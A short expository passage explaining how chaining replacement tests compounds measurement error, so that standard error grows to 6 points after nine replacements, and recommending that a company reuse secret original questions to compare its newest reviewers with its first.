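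Each replacement also adds uncertainty. If the company measures the gap between each test and the next with a standard error of 2 points, the standard error for a comparison with the original test is 6 points after nine replacements (2 × √9), assuming the errors are independent. The company could then easily miss a real decline of 5 points. Comparing each test only with the one before it has the same weakness as judging each year's checking by last year's. The company can avoid much of the problem by keeping some of the original questions secret and reusing them every few years to compare its newest reviewers directly with its first.
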